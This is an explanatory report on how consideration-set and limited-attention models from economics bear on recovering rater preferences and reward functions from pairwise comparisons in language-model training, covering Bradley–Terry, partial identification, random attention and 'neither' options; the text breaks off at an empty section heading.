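# What consideration-set and attention models show about recovering preferences from pairwise comparisons

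## Two models of choice and what identification means

In consideration-set and attention models, people compare only some of the options available to them. A shopper facing a shelf of thirty shampoos might compare four and never consider the rest. The shopper may then buy a shampoo because they like it best of all thirty, or because they never noticed one they would have liked more. Economists and marketing researchers have spent decades working out when a record of choices can distinguish between these explanations.

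The same question now arises in the training of AI systems. Developers of language models hire raters to read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. They use these picks to fit a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The usual fitting procedure assumes that a pick depends on how good the two responses are, plus some random noise. If raters also miss things, the scores reflect both how good a response is and how noticeable its features are, and it is unclear whether pairwise comparisons alone are enough to separate the two.

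### Fitting a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models' answers. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. A preference dataset is a list of such records, each containing a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The menu, or set of options offered to the chooser, always has two members. In a forced choice, the rater must pick one and cannot answer "neither" or "tie".

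Getting from picks to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(a chosen over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(a) is the reward of response a, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each is chosen half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Equivalently, the log odds of choosing a over b (the logarithm of the probability of choosing a divided by the probability of choosing b) equal r(a) − r(b).

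Suppose a rater forms an impression of each response, equal to the response's value plus a random error, and picks the response with the higher impression. If the errors are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry. Economists use the same model for larger menus and call it multinomial logit.

Fitting works by maximum likelihood. The developer looks for the reward function that makes the recorded picks as probable as possible, which means maximising the average, over all records, of

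ln σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)).

Liu and colleagues describe how engineers replace the final output layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, the reward, and then adjust the parameters over small batches of comparisons. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the network has already computed. Fitting the model is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

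### What stays open even when the model is true

Assume for now that Bradley–Terry describes raters perfectly and that the supply of comparisons is endless. Two things about the rewards still remain undetermined.

Pairwise comparisons cannot identify the level of the rewards. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged, and therefore the choice probabilities too. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not show that the first response is better. Liu and colleagues recommend either fixing the level by convention or reading the scores only as comparisons. The unknown level does little harm in training, which depends on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt.

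The other is their unit. If u is the value of a response to the rater and s is the typical size of the random error, the log odds of choosing a over b are (u(a) − u(b)) / s. Doubling both the values and the errors changes nothing observable, so the fit recovers only u/s, which is value measured in units of noise. If careful and careless raters had identical values, the careful raters would produce a reward model with larger differences between responses. As long as s is the same in every comparison, this is no worse than not knowing whether a map is in miles or kilometres, but it becomes a serious problem when s varies between comparisons.

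Noise also makes it possible to measure the distances between responses, because a rater who never erred would reveal only their order. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied people who compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour. They proved that the standard model, in which preferences depend on the sum of rewards along each stretch, can fail to recover an adequate reward function when the preferences contain no noise.

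At best, comparisons recover reward differences, measured in units of the noise, between any two responses connected by a chain of comparisons. If a's reward exceeds b's by 1 and b's exceeds c's by 0.5, then a's exceeds c's by 1.5. The rest of this report examines what happens to this result when raters do not notice everything.

### Choice in two stages

Marketing researchers studied inattention by counting the products that buyers consider. In 1969 John Howard and Jagdish Sheth introduced the "evoked set", the handful of brands that come to a buyer's mind. In 1977 Peter Wright and Fredrick Barbour gave the idea its present name, the consideration set, meaning the part of the menu that the chooser weighs before choosing. *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) collected the measurements then available. Buyers considered a median of four out of more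 than thirty shampoos, about three brands of toothpaste, and, depending on the study, two to eight out of more than 160 cars.

They also cite an earlier calculation by Hauser, which found that consideration sets accounted for 78% of the explainable part of people's brand choices. A logit model built on paired-comparison measures of preference added the other 22%. That ratio can't be assumed to hold for reward models, because cutting thirty brands to four removes most of the uncertainty before preference comes in, and a menu of two leaves far less to cut. But the calculation does show that consideration can settle much of a choice before the comparison starts.

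Hauser and Wernerfelt later explained such short lists as sensible behaviour. In their model, a consumer adds a brand to the set only if the expected improvement in the best available option is worth the mental effort of considering one more. Consideration therefore depends on the value the consumer expects, so a brand's absence from the set is weak evidence that the consumer expected little from it.

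The general formula is Charles Manski's, from 1977, according to Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*. It treats the consideration set as a hidden random event. To get the probability of a choice, take each set the person might have considered, multiply its probability by the probability of the choice given that set, and add up. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A Random Attention Model*, use a version in which preferences are fixed and all the randomness lies in attention:

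P(a chosen from S) = the sum of μ(T | S) over all subsets T of S in which a is the best option

Let μ(T | S) be the probability that a person facing menu S considers exactly the set T. Under full consideration, an assumption of the Bradley–Terry model, the person always considers the whole menu, so μ(S | S) = 1.

Suppose the rater prefers a to b. In the consideration-set model, a wins whenever the rater considers both responses or a alone, and b wins only when the rater considers b alone. In Bradley–Terry, by contrast, b wins because the rater considers both responses and misjudges them. Manski's general version of the consideration-set model allows both overlooking and misjudgment at once.

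Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026), in *Revealed Attentional Interference*, restate a well-known observation that, because the formula is so general, any choice data are compatible with any preference. To see why, suppose that people only ever consider one option at a time, and that the probability of considering each option equals the share of choices it received. The formula then reproduces the data exactly, whatever the preference. Every positive result in this literature therefore assumes some restriction on μ, and the debate is over which restrictions are believable.

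Henry Block and Jacob Marschak described the difficulty in 1960, before economists had the formula, in a passage that Caplin (2016) quotes at length in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*. In their example, a man offered two objects, a and b, sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. He may have trouble perceiving their relevant characteristics, or he may perceive them perfectly and find the objects almost equally desirable. Block and Marschak called the two causes "perceptibility" and "desirability". They thought that separating them might matter for predicting what people would do if only one changed, but they doubted that choice frequencies were enough to separate them. Caplin concludes that economists must collect other kinds of data.

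### One split, many explanations

Suppose response a beats response b in 70% of a very large number of comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This is a modest advantage, slightly smaller than the model's noise scale of 1.

Another rater might firmly prefer a but notice the difference between the responses only 40% of the time. This rater always chooses a when they notice the difference and otherwise flips a coin, so a wins in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 of comparisons. In terms of consideration sets, the rater considers both responses 40% of the time, a alone 30% of the time and b alone 30% of the time. The choice data are exactly the same as before.

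A Bradley–Terry reward model scores both cases at 0.85, although they mean very different things. In one, both answers to a medical question are correct and a is slightly better organised. In the other, b recommends ten times the safe dose in the middle of its fourth paragraph, and most raters skim. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calls the first kind of comparison hard because close and the second hard because hidden.

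A range of cases lies between these. Let the value gap Δ be the difference in value between the two options as the rater would judge it after noticing everything relevant. Suppose a rater who notices the difference chooses a with probability σ(Δ), and a rater who misses it flips a fair coin. Each row below produces a 70–30 split.

| How often the rater notices the difference | Share choosing a when noticing | Value gap Δ |
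|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 60% | 83% | 1.61 |
| 50% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 41% | 99% | 4.39 |
| 40% | 100% | no finite value |

The table stops at 40% because below that the coin flips would keep a's total below 70% even if every attentive comparison went to a.

Response a is the better one in every row, but a majority does not always show which option raters value more. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, works out when it does. If inattentive raters choose by a fair coin flip, the majority favours the better option, however often raters are inattentive. If inattention favours one option, the threshold moves away from 1/2. Let γ₁ be the probability that the rater considers only the first option and γ₀ the probability that the rater considers only the second, and suppose that neither depends on the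 options' values. The first option is then better exactly when its share exceeds 1/2 + (γ₁ − γ₀)/2.

If raters read only the left-hand response half the time, and choose it whenever they do, its share has to exceed 75% to show that most raters who read both prefer it. A 70% share means that only 40% of the raters who read both chose it, so the right-hand response is better even though the majority chose the left.

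Other comparisons could partly settle how often the rater flips the coin. Komarova points out that singleton consideration sets keep choice probabilities away from 0 and 1, because each option gets some share of the choices regardless of merit. If the same rater splits 95–5 on another pair, and flips a fair coin equally often on all pairs, then they flip it at most 10% of the time. The value gap in the 70–30 pair would then be between 0.85 and 0.96, which is nearly as good as knowing it. But the rater may not flip the coin equally often on all pairs. A 95–5 split probably comes from a pair where the difference was easy to see, so it is weak evidence of how often the same rater catches a wrong dose in the fourth paragraph.

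### Identification

Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. If the data would only narrow it to a set of values, the quantity is partially identified. Economists call the first case "point identified" when they need to distinguish the two. In work on partial identification, such as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), the goal is to find the sharp identification region, which contains all the values, and only the values, that fit both the data and the assumptions.

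The table shows how much the conclusions from the same 70–30 split depend on assumptions. Under full consideration, the split point-identifies the value gap at 0.85. Under the fair-coin assumption, with an unknown rate of noticing, it identifies only a lower bound of 0.85. If there were also outside reason to think that raters notice at least half the time, the gap would lie between 0.85 and 2.20. If μ may be anything, the split does not identify even the sign of the gap.

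*Bounded Attention and Attenuated Elasticities* (2026) describes a close parallel in demand estimation, involving elasticities, which measure how strongly purchases respond to prices. A market of inattentive buyers with a high elasticity produces the same prices and market shares as a market of fully attentive buyers with a lower one. Since attention cannot exceed 100%, the elasticity that a standard estimator recovers is a lower bound on the true one. An upper bound requires a minimum level of attention, which has to come from other studies.

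Identification does not depend on sample size. With 100 comparisons split 70–30, the usual 95% confidence interval for the Bradley–Terry difference runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.3. With 10,000 comparisons split the same way, it runs from 0.80 to 0.89. The extra labels give a more precise estimate of the 70%, and hence of the lower bound on the value gap, but every row of the table fits the larger dataset as well as it fitted the smaller one. The narrow interval correctly measures sampling error within a model that may be wrong. Crawford and colleagues make the corresponding point for consumer data, where an analyst who assigns buyers options they never considered will generally get estimates that converge to the wrong values, however many purchases the dataset contains.

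Identification is also separate from the choice of estimator. Knox and colleagues define identifiability as a property of the model that generates the preferences, whatever algorithm later learns from them. If two different reward functions generate the same preferences, no algorithm can determine which one produced them. Xing applies this to the obvious engineering remedies. A larger network can match the 70% more closely, but this doesn't help choose between the explanations, because they all match it already. A Bayesian prior will favour one row of the table over another, but the answer then comes from the prior. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem because it keeps the Bradley–Terry link between choices and rewards.

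Some purposes don't require separating preference from attention. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of preferences and a stable form of limited consideration, one can always construct a full-consideration model with the same demand by giving each overlooked option a utility too low for it to be chosen. A standard formula for how much money would compensate consumers for a change still holds in the constructed model, so an economist who wants only that number need not know who noticed what. Neither does a developer who wants to predict raters' picks. The separation does matter when training a language model against the scores, because merits and faults that raters didn't notice don't affect those scores.

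### Three ways to overlook something

"Noticing the difference" has been doing a lot of work so far, and it covers failures with different consequences.

A rater may overlook a whole option, as in the original consideration-set case, where a shopper never sees one of the shampoos. This can happen even with two responses side by side on a screen, when a rater reads the first, finds it acceptable and clicks on it without reading the second. This limits how often the overlooked response can win. If a tenth of raters read only b and choose it, a cannot win more than 90% of the time, no matter how good it is.

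A rater may read both responses but overlook a feature of one, such as an invented citation or a wrong dose, and then compare them competently without it. Suppose that a is the friendlier response, which is worth 0.85 to the rater, but contains an error that would count 3 against it. If every rater misses the error, 70% will choose a, but if every rater catches it, the value gap becomes −2.15 and only about 10% will. Missing a feature can thus reverse a preference even when no rater flips a coin.

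Alternatively, a rater may take in both responses and all their features but misjudge the size of the difference because they put too little effort into weighing it. A common model of this, with roots in the economic theory of rational inattention, multiplies the value gap by an attention multiplier, β, before it enters the log odds. A gap of 1.7 with β = 0.5 gives log odds of 0.85, and so again a 70–30 split. Low effort of this kind pulls choices towards an even split but does not reverse which response is chosen more often. It also puts no ceiling on the better response's share of choices, which gets arbitrarily close to 100% as the gap grows, provided β stays above zero.

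## What menus of different sizes reveal, and what pairs leave out

When people overlook whole options, economists can recover some of their preferences from how choices change as the menu grows or shrinks. This requires only weak assumptions about attention, but it also requires menus of three or more options, which pairwise comparisons never provide.

### Any choices fit any preference

In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) start from the negative result that any preference can explain any choices if people may have noticed only what they chose. They credit this result, which Cheung and colleagues restate, to the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

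*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar result about inferring rewards from behaviour. It models a person as a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The person's behaviour is p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. Such a planner corresponds to the shopper who only notices what they end up buying. The proof assumes that the observer already knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation, so further observation wouldn't help.

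Armstrong and Mindermann show that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such contrived ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. A person who competently pursues R also acts just like one who pursues the opposite of R and gets everything backwards, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

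Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the explanation most of us would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. But the tie between R and its opposite is enough to show that simplicity can't settle even the direction of a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst must add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which observation can't supply. The economists' results show how weak such an assumption can be when the menu varies.

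### Removing an option

Let Γ(S) be the consideration set of a person who faces menu S. Masatlioglu and colleagues call Γ an attention filter if removing an overlooked option never changes what the person considers:

Γ(S without x) = Γ(S) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

Someone who doesn't know that x exists satisfies this condition, since they can't react to its disappearance. So does a buyer who looks only at the three cheapest suppliers. The condition also holds for people who decide rationally what to consider, like the shoppers in Hauser and Wernerfelt's cost model. If c wasn't worth considering while an ignored product d was on the shelf, it still isn't worth considering once d is gone. The exception is a menu that itself carries information, as when a shopper infers from a gap on the shelf that a product is popular.

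Suppose a person chooses x from a menu that includes y, but chooses something other than x when y is removed. If they had overlooked y, removing it would have left their consideration set unchanged, and they would have chosen x again. So they must have considered y, and since they still chose x, they prefer x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the only preferences choices reveal are those found in this way and those that follow from them by transitivity (if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z).

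Their main example has three options. A person picks x from {x, y, z}, x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. The pairwise choices run in a circle, so no single ranking explains them under full consideration. With limited attention, at least two explanations work:

| True ranking, best first | Considered from {x, y, z} | From {x, y} | From {y, z} | From {x, z} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z, x, y | x, y | x, y | y | x, z |
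| x, y, z | x, y, z | x, y | y, z | z |

Both explanations rank x above y, and the proof shows that any explanation must, because removing y from the full menu switches the choice from x to z. Option z could be best, worst or, in a third explanation that also fits, between the other two. Without the choice from {x, y, z}, all six possible rankings would fit the three pairwise choices, so we could no longer infer that x is better than y.

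Choices from larger menus can also overturn a preference inferred from unanimous pairwise choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a supermarket with two aisles, each with room for two products, and a customer who only visits the first. The customer likes t best, then x, then z, then y. The store always puts y and z in the first aisle, x is too bulky to share an aisle with y, and t goes in the first aisle only if there is room. When the store stocks only x and y, the customer sees only y and buys it every time. They never buy x while y is in stock, even when the store carries other products.

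Yet their other choices reveal that they prefer x to y. With all four products in stock, they buy z. Without y they buy x, so they prefer z to y. If z is also missing, they buy t, so they prefer x to z. They therefore prefer x to y, although they would choose y every time the two were compared as a pair.

The method depends on choices that look inconsistent. If a person's choices all agree with one ranking, removing an option they didn't choose never changes what they choose, so the method reveals no preference. The person may have considered every option and followed that ranking, or may have noticed only the option they chose.

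### When choices are random

People don't choose the same way every time. The Random Attention Model of Cattaneo and colleagues, in which only attention is random, allows for this. It restricts attention with one assumption, monotonic attention:

μ(T | S) ≤ μ(T | S without b), for any b that is in S but not in T

Consideration sets compete for the person's attention, and removing b eliminates the sets that contain it. A set T that never contained b should therefore be at least as likely as before. Many earlier models of attention satisfy this condition, including attention filters and models in which a person notices each option with its own fixed probability.

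The model uses violations of regularity, the principle that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already on it. Multinomial logit obeys regularity, as does any model in which people consider every option and only their utilities vary at random. People sometimes violate it. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy that is clearly worse than product a leads more people to choose a.

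To see why a violation reveals a preference, let π(a | S) be the probability that a person chooses a from menu S, and suppose this is higher than π(a | S without b). When the person chooses a without considering b, they are choosing from a consideration set that, by monotonic attention, is at least as likely once b is removed. They would still choose a from that set, so these choices contribute at most π(a | S without b) to π(a | S). Since π(a | S) is larger, the person must sometimes consider both a and b and choose a, which means they prefer a to b.

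In one of Cattaneo and colleagues' examples, a person chooses a two-thirds of the time from {a, b, c} but only half the time from {a, b} or {a, c}. So at least a sixth of the time with the full menu, they considered b but chose a, and the same is true of c. This reveals that a is the best of the three but not how b compares with c. Applied to the attraction effect, the theorem implies that people prefer a to the decoy, which is correct because the experimenters designed the decoy to be worse.

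More detailed assumptions about attention reveal more of a person's preference order, but they can also get that order wrong. Cattaneo and colleagues describe a hypothetical shopper who likes c best, then a, then b, and whose main search engine lists c last. The logit attention model, which gives each possible consideration set a fixed weight, fits this shopper's choices perfectly but ranks c at the bottom. Monotonic attention reveals only that the shopper prefers a to b, which is correct.

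If the choice probabilities never violate regularity, monotonic attention gives no information about preferences. Even if raters chose from menus of two, three and four responses and multinomial logit fitted every choice probability exactly, every ranking of the responses would still be compatible with monotonic attention. So a perfect fit on larger menus would not prove that raters had considered every response.

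### Pairs alone

Suppose every menu is a pair. Removing b from {a, b} leaves only a, which the rater must choose with probability 1. To violate regularity, a would have to win more than 100% of its comparisons with b, which is impossible, so the Random Attention Model reveals no preference between any two responses. Attention filters reveal none either, because a choice can't switch away from a when a is the only option left.

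It follows that every ranking of the responses fits every possible set of win rates. Given any ranking, suppose the higher-ranked response in a pair wins a share w of the comparisons. The model produces exactly this share if the rater considers both responses with probability w and only the lower-ranked one with probability 1 − w. Monotonic attention allows this because it requires only that the rater be no more likely to consider a response alone when it has a rival than when it has none, which is always true.

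If a beats b in 90% of comparisons, a may be better and raters see only b in the other 10%, or b may be better and raters see only a in 90% of comparisons. With five responses, all 120 possible rankings fit the win rates, no matter how many votes are collected.

*Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a different assumption, that a person is at least as likely to notice an option in a small menu as in a larger one that contains it. Suppose that a person chooses a 60% of the time from {a, b, c} but only 45% of the time from {a, b}. They must notice a at least 60% of the time in the larger menu, and so at least 60% of the time in the pair. If a were better than b, they would choose it from the pair whenever they noticed it. They choose it only 45% of the time, so b must be better than a. Under monotonic attention, the same figures instead imply that a is better than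 c. Both arguments need the choices from {a, b, c}, and without them neither assumption reveals any preference.

Some developers ask raters to rank several responses to a prompt and then split each ranking into pairs, so that a ranking of four responses, a, b, c and d, yields six comparisons. This doesn't supply the missing variation in menus, because the theorems compare what people choose when b is available with what they choose when it isn't, and here the rater saw all four responses throughout. The recorded comparison of a with c is taken from the ranking of all four, and it may differ from what the rater would have chosen on seeing only a and c.

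Deleting b from a ranking can move a up but never down, so if a came first in half of the rankings, it still comes first in at least half of them. Regularity therefore always holds when b is deleted this way, whatever the raters noticed. To actually vary the menu, a developer would have to show {a, b, c} to some randomly chosen raters and {a, c} to the others, and ask each rater for the best response. Even then, as Cattaneo and colleagues point out, pooling different people's choices is legitimate only if they share the same preference and differ only in what they notice.

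### How much attention a majority needs

Pairs provide no menu variation, so the other way to learn from them is to assume that raters pay a certain amount of attention. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that choices reveal the complete ranking if people always consider at least two options. For a pair, however, that means assuming that raters consider both options, which is the assumption in doubt.

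Cattaneo and colleagues propose something weaker. They call a person φ-attentive at binaries, where φ is a number between 1/2 and 1, if for every pair

μ({a, b} | {a, b}) ≥ ((1 − φ) / φ) × the larger of μ({a} | {a, b}) and μ({b} | {a, b})

With φ = 1/2, the person considers both options at least as often as they consider only a, and at least as often as they consider only b. With φ = 2/3, they consider both at least half as often as they consider only a, and at least half as often as they consider only b. With φ = 1, the assumption doesn't restrict how often they consider both.

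Under this assumption, an option *a* that wins more than a share φ of its comparisons is the better one. If the probability that the person considers only *a* were above φ, the formula would require the probability that they consider both options to be above 1 − φ, and the two would add up to more than 1. So the person considers only *a* at most a share φ of the time. If *a* wins more often than that, it must have won some comparisons in which the person considered both, which means they prefer *a*. In *Attention Overload*, Cattaneo and colleagues assume this upper limit directly and reach the same conclusion.

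A simulation by Cattaneo and colleagues, with five options and all 26 menus of two or more, shows what the assumption can add. The simulated chooser considers both members of a pair two-thirds of the time and each one alone a sixth of the time, so the better option wins 83% of comparisons. Even with unlimited data, monotonic attention alone can determine the order of the four worst options but not the position of the best one. Setting φ at 0.80 rules out the ranking that puts the best option last, but setting it at 0.85 does not, since that is above the 83% win rate.

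Choice data can show that φ is too low. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with 65% of the votes, any φ below 0.65 would imply a circular preference. But pairwise data can never show that φ is high enough, because φ = 1 fits any set of pairwise choices. The choice of φ therefore depends on what the analyst believes about how raters read.

Suppose a wins 70% of comparisons. In this model, a rater who considers both responses always picks the better one. Anyone who believes b is better must therefore believe that raters considered only a in every comparison a won, and that they considered both responses in at most 30% of comparisons.

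That figure assumes that raters who consider both responses never misjudge them. If they sometimes do, less inattention is needed to overturn the majority. Komarova's threshold allows for such errors. Under it, b is the better response if the probability that a rater considers only a exceeds the probability that a rater considers only b by more than 40 percentage points.

Even 40 points seems a lot for two texts side by side on a screen. A shopper overlooks some shampoos because there are thirty of them, but a rater has only two responses to read and is there to read them. Some raters will skip one anyway, especially if the responses are long and the pay is per comparison. But for the majority to favour the worse response, raters would also have to skip the same response each time. If they read only the left-hand response, and the software randomly chooses which one goes there, they will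 consider each response alone equally often, and the majority will still favour the better one.

Inattention could overturn a 70% majority only if something about *a* made raters read it and ignore *b* in more than two comparisons out of five. This might happen if *a* is one paragraph and *b* is five pages, but it is hard to believe that raters generally behave this way. So a φ of 0.7 or even somewhat lower looks reasonable for this kind of inattention, although this is a judgement about the task that only evidence about how raters read could confirm.

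The assumption does not help if raters read both responses but miss something in one of them. A rater who reads every word but doesn't realise that a dose is wrong has still considered both options, so they satisfy the assumption at any value of φ. The last step of the proof then fails, because the rater chose between the responses as they understood them, unaware of the error. If every rater missed the wrong dose, the dangerous response could win 100% of comparisons.

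### Rewards inferred from the wrong menu

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In the opening example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging, the only bag they noticed. The robot assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper bag with more peanuts, so it concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

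Their experiments used simulated demonstrations instead of comparisons. A simulated person had to cross a grid containing lava, and showed the robot the best of the routes they were considering. From this route and the set it assumed the person had considered, the robot inferred how the person felt about lava and about longer routes, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for larger menus. The researchers then measured regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on this inference rather than the one it would have made from the correct set.

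The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, since the robot often ended up with an equally good route, but the means varied widely. Assuming too many routes did no harm on average if the person had considered the best one (mean regret −0.04). If the person had overlooked the best route, the mean rose to 0.23. It reached 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, when the robot also left out some routes that the person had considered. In the worst cases, the person's pick was the worst route in the robot's assumed set, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava. These numbers are specific to small artificial grids with mostly random choice sets, but the way the worst case arises also matters for raters.

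Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large choice set. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model already does this by assuming that the rater considered the whole menu. This offers some protection in larger menus, because a person who considered at least two options rejected one that was worse than their pick, so the pick can't be the worst option in the assumed set. But a rater who overlooks one of two responses has rejected nothing. If the overlooked response was better, the rater's pick is the worst option in the assumed set, as in the peanut example.

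Freedman and colleagues also proved that mistakes about the choice set can cancel out on average. This requires that the person would make the same pick from the actual set and the set the robot assumes, and that the robot is as likely to assume too few options as too many. A robot that assumes full consideration fails the second condition because it can only assume too many.

A developer who knew that a rater had considered only a would learn nothing about the rewards from the pick, because the rater would have chosen a whatever the rewards were. In a Bradley–Terry model, however, the pick counts as evidence that r(a) is greater than r(b), and the record is identical to that of a rater who read both responses carefully.

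## What a "neither" option adds

A "neither" button lets a rater who has taken in nothing about either response avoid picking one. How much a developer learns from it depends on why raters press it. The main theorem on the subject assumes that people choose neither only because nothing on the menu caught their attention.

### Independent consideration

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, describe a chooser who notices each option a with its own probability γ(a), strictly between 0 and 1. Noticing one option makes noticing another neither more nor less likely, and γ(a) stays the same whatever else is on the menu. The chooser has a fixed ranking and picks the best option they noticed. If they noticed none, they choose nothing, as when a shopper walks out of the shop or a chess player runs out of time. The choice probabilities are therefore

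P(a chosen from S) = γ(a) × the product of (1 − γ(b)) over every b in S that ranks above a

P(neither chosen from S) = the product of (1 − γ(b)) over every b in S

The chooser picks option a when they notice it and miss every better option, so worse options don't appear in the formula for a's share. The identification proof relies on this. Removing b from a menu that contains a leaves a's share unchanged if b ranks below a, but multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ(b)), which is always more than 1, if b ranks above a. So a is better than b if and only if removing b leaves a's share unchanged. The attention probabilities can also be recovered, because γ(a), the probability of noticing a, is the share a receives when it is the only option or the best one on the menu.

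Choices in this model never violate regularity, so monotonic attention alone would reveal nothing about the chooser's ranking. The extra information comes from assuming that each γ is a fixed number. Manzini and Mariotti show that if γ(a) may change with the menu, every ranking fits every set of choice probabilities, including the probabilities of choosing "neither".

### A pair with a "neither" button

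Suppose raters compare responses a and b, and may also answer "neither". Response a is better, and raters notice it with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.5. Then a wins 0.6 of the time, b wins 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the time, and raters answer "neither" the remaining 0.2 of the time.

Now suppose that b is better, but raters notice it with probability 0.2 and notice a with probability 0.75. Response b wins 0.2 of the time, a wins 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and "neither" again gets 0.2. The two rankings produce identical data. The same happens whenever all three shares are above zero, so the ranking can't be recovered from a single pair, even with a "neither" button.

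Showing raters a by itself and letting them accept or reject it reveals whether a or b is better. They accept a 60% of the time if a is better and 75% of the time if b is. In the 2012 working-paper version, Manzini and Mariotti remark in passing that the shares from one such pair identify the whole model. That is true only if the analyst also sees choices from single-option menus, as their theorem assumes.

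With three or more responses, pairs are enough, provided that each comes with a "neither" button. Manzini and Mariotti derive

γ(a) = 1 − √( N(a,b) × N(a,c) / N(b,c) )

where N(a,b) is the share of "neither" answers when the menu is a and b. Add a third response c to the example, ranked last, with γ(c) = 0.4. The "neither" shares are 0.20 for a and b, 0.24 for a and c, and 0.30 for b and c. The formula gives γ(a) = 1 − √0.16 = 0.6. Since a also wins 60% of its comparisons with b, it never loses a comparison in which raters noticed it, so it must be the better of the two.

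The formula works only if raters notice the two responses independently, which is doubtful when the same tired or hurried person reads both. Suppose half the raters notice any given response 90% of the time and the other half only 30%. The average is 60%, but every pair gets 25% "neither" answers, so the formula gives 50%. An analyst would at least see that something was wrong, because the best response would win 60% of its comparisons while supposedly being noticed in only 50%.

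Comparing these results with single-option menus works better. In this example, raters accept the better response 60% of the time when they see it alone and still choose it 60% of the time when it has a rival, while the worse response drops from 60% to 15%. This test still assumes that adding b doesn't make raters less likely to notice a. If a second long text distracts them, a's share can fall even though a is better.

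### Taking the button away

Most preference datasets contain no "neither" answers. One way to extend the model to forced choice is to assume that a rater who notices nothing looks again until they notice something. Each response's new share is its old share divided by their combined old share. In the 60–20–20 example, response a now wins 75% of the time, and the odds in its favour are still 3 to 1.

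When a ranks above b, the odds of a over b are γ(a) / [(1 − γ(a)) × γ(b)]. One pair supplies one number, which has to fix two attention probabilities and a ranking, and it plainly can't. With three responses, ranked a, b, c from best to worst, the log odds are

ℓ(a over b) = ln γ(a) − ln(1 − γ(a)) − ln γ(b)

ℓ(b over c) = ln γ(b) − ln(1 − γ(b)) − ln γ(c)

ℓ(c over a) = −ln γ(a) + ln(1 − γ(a)) + ln γ(c)

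Adding the three log odds around the loop gives the cycle sum. Everything cancels except −ln(1 − γ(b)), where b is the middle response, so the sum is always positive. Xing proves that a single score per response fits the data exactly only when every cycle sum is zero. A Bradley–Terry model therefore never perfectly fits data from these raters, even though they all share one fixed ranking.

They can even produce a cycle. Manzini and Mariotti give an example in which the chooser notices the best option with probability 4/9, the middle one with probability 1/2 and the worst with probability 9/10. The best is chosen more often than the middle one, the middle one more often than the worst, and the worst more often than the best, because the chooser notices the worst far more often.

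If γ is 0.6 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.4 for c, the odds are 3 for a over b, 2.5 for b over c and 3.75 for a over c. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds for a over c would have to be 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. They are half that because 1 − γ(b) is 0.5.

An analyst who sees only these odds can rule out three of the six rankings, because the sum around the loop from a to b to c is positive and those three run the other way round. Of the remaining three, the ranking b, c, a would need γ(a) to be 3.75, which is impossible for a probability. That leaves a, b, c and the ranking c, a, b, which fits exactly with γ of 0.118 for c, 0.5 for a and 0.333 for b. The analyst therefore learns that a ranks above b, but not whether c is the best of the three or the worst.

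This partial success depends on assuming that raters who notice nothing look again. If they flip a coin instead, the odds become 2.33, 1.86 and 2.57. The look-again formula fits these odds perfectly, but it gives a γ(b) of about 0.41 instead of the true 0.5. With only three responses, the forced choices can't show whether raters looked again or flipped a coin.

### Four responses and more

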